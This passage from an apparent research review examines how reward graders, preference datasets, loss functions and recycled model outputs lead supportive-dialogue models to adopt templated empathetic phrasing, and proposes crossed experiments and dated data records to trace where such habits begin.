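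Even training with random rewards can appear to work. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. It also reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines one proposed explanation, that limiting the size of each update favours answers that were already likely. If so, an opening phrase that is already common could become more common even though no grader or annotator preferred it.

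Uniform random numbers also have a different spread from a real grader's scores. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) avoids this by giving one copy of a model the rewards that a second copy earned, regardless of what the first copy answered. A support team could do something similar by shuffling the grader's eight scores within each group. The policy would then receive realistic scores unrelated to what it wrote.

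Selecting the best of n answers, as Kirk and colleagues did, tests the grader without training the model. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. Raising this limit to 5 nats would take about 400 answers per prompt. A fair comparison therefore uses an early training checkpoint with a similar divergence. If the template's share is 60% after selection and 80% after training at equal KL, training has increased the share beyond what the grader's choices alone explain.

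The judge is an imperfect control because its developer may have trained it on similar preference data. Changing the starting model doesn't isolate the effect of one habit, since two models differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint to use the template more or less often would be more precise. Clay and colleagues did this with a film quotation, rewarding a model only when its answer contained the exact words. A small Qwen3 model that initially produced the quotation 0.5% of the time reached 10%, but it reached 99% when prior fine-tuning had raised its starting rate to 14%. With partial credit for near misses, the original version reached almost 50%. An empathy grader also gives intermediate scores, so a rare template might spread more easily than the 10% result suggests.

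### The same pairs with different losses

DPO shows whether the template can spread without a separate reward model, but the result may depend on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with several losses. The table shows the share of sampled answers that were repetitive or nearly empty:

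| Loss | Demand (nats per token) | Usual training | Three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | – |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

A loss's demand is how far the chosen answer must lead the rejected one before the loss almost stops pushing them apart. Li and colleagues place this point where the scaled difference in scores reaches 5. The per-token loss averages log-probabilities over the answer and multiplies by β = 0.12, so its demand is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO adds up the log-probabilities instead. With β = 0.1 and an average answer of 182 tokens, its demand is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. Given the same preference pairs, the per-token loss therefore keeps pushing until the lead is about 150 times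 as large as under DPO.

In the collapsed runs, the model's internal state had shifted in the same direction for chosen and rejected answers. These losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so they hardly penalise a shift that affects both. In four collapsing runs on a separate dataset about driving decisions, the shift lowered the scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7. The shift also raised the probability of a single token ("Conf" on the UltraFeedback pairs) until the model wrote little else.

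The study shows that the optimisation method can determine whether a policy collapses when the data stays the same. It doesn't show that a loss can create templated empathy, because a model that comforts everyone in the same words is still fluent, unlike one that repeats "Conf". A team that uses DPO as a control should report its β and amount of training, and shouldn't assume that another loss would give the same result. Most of these runs used one seed, and Li and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training, not at equal KL.

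Across 17 runs, the policies that ranked new pairs of answers most accurately tended to write the samples that an outside reward model scored lowest (rank correlation −0.78), so measuring ranking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### The closest experiments

No published study of supportive dialogue appears to test different graders and preference datasets in every combination. The most similar study is about politeness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms, DPO and PPO. They asked each checkpoint to choose how someone would describe something like a friend's bad cake, with options such as "not amazing". From the choices, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative and to being kind.

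Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, but the differences between the Qwen and Llama starting models persisted with either dataset. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, trained on parts of both datasets, so changing the dataset changed the supervised fine-tuning examples but not the grader. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the starting model from that of the data, but doesn't test the effect of the grader. It also can't measure variety in wording, because the answers were multiple choice.

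*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed the grader in two existing training methods for supportive dialogue, RLVER and MICA. The new grader writes new scoring criteria for each turn, so it can favour reassurance early in a conversation and practical help later. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the new grader, the RLVER policy used less paraphrasing and advice and more reappraisal. The MICA policy, which had relied on paraphrasing, asked more questions and gave more information and encouragement.

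Changing the grader therefore changed which tactics the policies used, and the change depended on the training method. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policies did not converge on a fixed strategy. But their evidence is the average rate of each tactic, so each policy could still be repeating its own sequence of tactics with everyone.

The new grader also came with new data, including 2,800 human preference pairs, so the two changed together. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data by also training a policy with their grader as it was before it learned from the preference pairs. That policy scored 28 out of 100 in simulated support conversations, compared with 91 for the full version. They don't report which tactics the lower-scoring policy used. Labelling its replies would show how learning from the pairs affected tactics for this one grader. Repeating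 both versions with a second base model would cover all four combinations of grader version and base model.

*FACES* (2026) removes the reward's components one at a time in another emotional-support system and changes nothing else. The complete reward produced the greatest variety of three-word sequences, and removing the fixed-format requirement reduced diversity substantially. A rigid format for the whole output, including its reasoning steps, evidently doesn't have to make the wording more uniform.

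### When a model's answers become the next dataset

A crossed experiment can still misidentify where a phrase came from if the preference data contains answers from earlier policies. Suppose that in January a grader gives higher scores to replies containing "You're not alone in this", and training raises the phrase's share from 30% to 80% of replies. In June, the developer samples new pairs of answers from this policy, and in most pairs both answers contain the phrase. When only one does, annotators choose it half the time, so the new grader doesn't score replies higher for containing the phrase. The developer also fine-tunes the next model on the policy's best answers, so that model starts with the phrase in about 80% of its replies.

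An auditor in June would find a neutral grader and a dataset full of the phrase. Retraining with two June graders might show no grader effect. Both results would be correct for June, but the habit began with a grader that the developer no longer uses.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) followed this kind of recycling over four rounds in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They began with a Mistral model trained on 10,000 preference pairs. In each round, the model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, a grader picked the better one, and the model trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then labelled the most prominent features of the answers, such as tone, clarity or vividness. The mix of features moved away from the initial model's both when an outside reward model did the grading and when the model graded its own answers.

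This suggests that the drift doesn't require an outside grader, although a model that grades itself still uses preferences it learned from the first pairs. The comparison can't show which kind of grading causes more drift, because the runs with the outside grader used a penalty ten times weaker (β = 0.01 instead of 0.1).

Their remedy keeps the mix of features close to the one in the original human data. A classifier predicts which features suit each new prompt, and an adjustment then makes the totals over all prompts match the human proportions. The model receives the chosen features as instructions before it answers. Giving both answers in a pair the same instructions made them too similar to compare well, so each answer got its own version of the instructions. With this method, the mix changed little over the four rounds, and answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 and 2,412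 for the two ordinary methods.

The method is relevant to templated empathy because it controls how common a feature is across all prompts. A support team could set target proportions for tactics in the same way, so that fewer replies open with validation. But matching human proportions across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee that each reply suits the person receiving it. The warehouse worker might still get validation when she needs an answer about her landlord. Keeping the proportions stable also doesn't show what would otherwise have changed them.

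To find where a habit began, the developer needs dated copies of the graders, preference pairs, fine-tuning examples and checkpoints, with a record of which model wrote each answer and who or what labelled it. In the example, the developer could train four new policies from the January model as it was before fine-tuning, one for each combination of January or June fine-tuning examples and January or June grader. If the January grader started the habit, policies fine-tuned on the January examples should pick up the phrase when trained with the January grader but not with the June grader. Policies fine-tuned on the June examples should, in that case, already use it often before reinforcement learning begins.

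The developer could then remove every June example written by a policy trained with the January grader, and fine-tune again. If the phrase becomes rare, it entered the data through those examples. The prompts and number of examples should stay the same, because users in June may have written about different problems.

Some systems also reuse data within a single run. In *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), one set of preference pairs trains the reward model, and its preferred answers form a library that guides the policy during conversations. Replacing the pairs would change both the reward and the text the policy reads, so a team would have to replace the library and the reward model's pairs separately to distinguish the two effects.

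Dated copies can't trace a habit that came from another company's model. For Huang and colleagues' preference pairs, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidate replies, and people chose between them. If all three models already used the same comforting phrase, only the companies that trained them have the graders and data needed to find out why.
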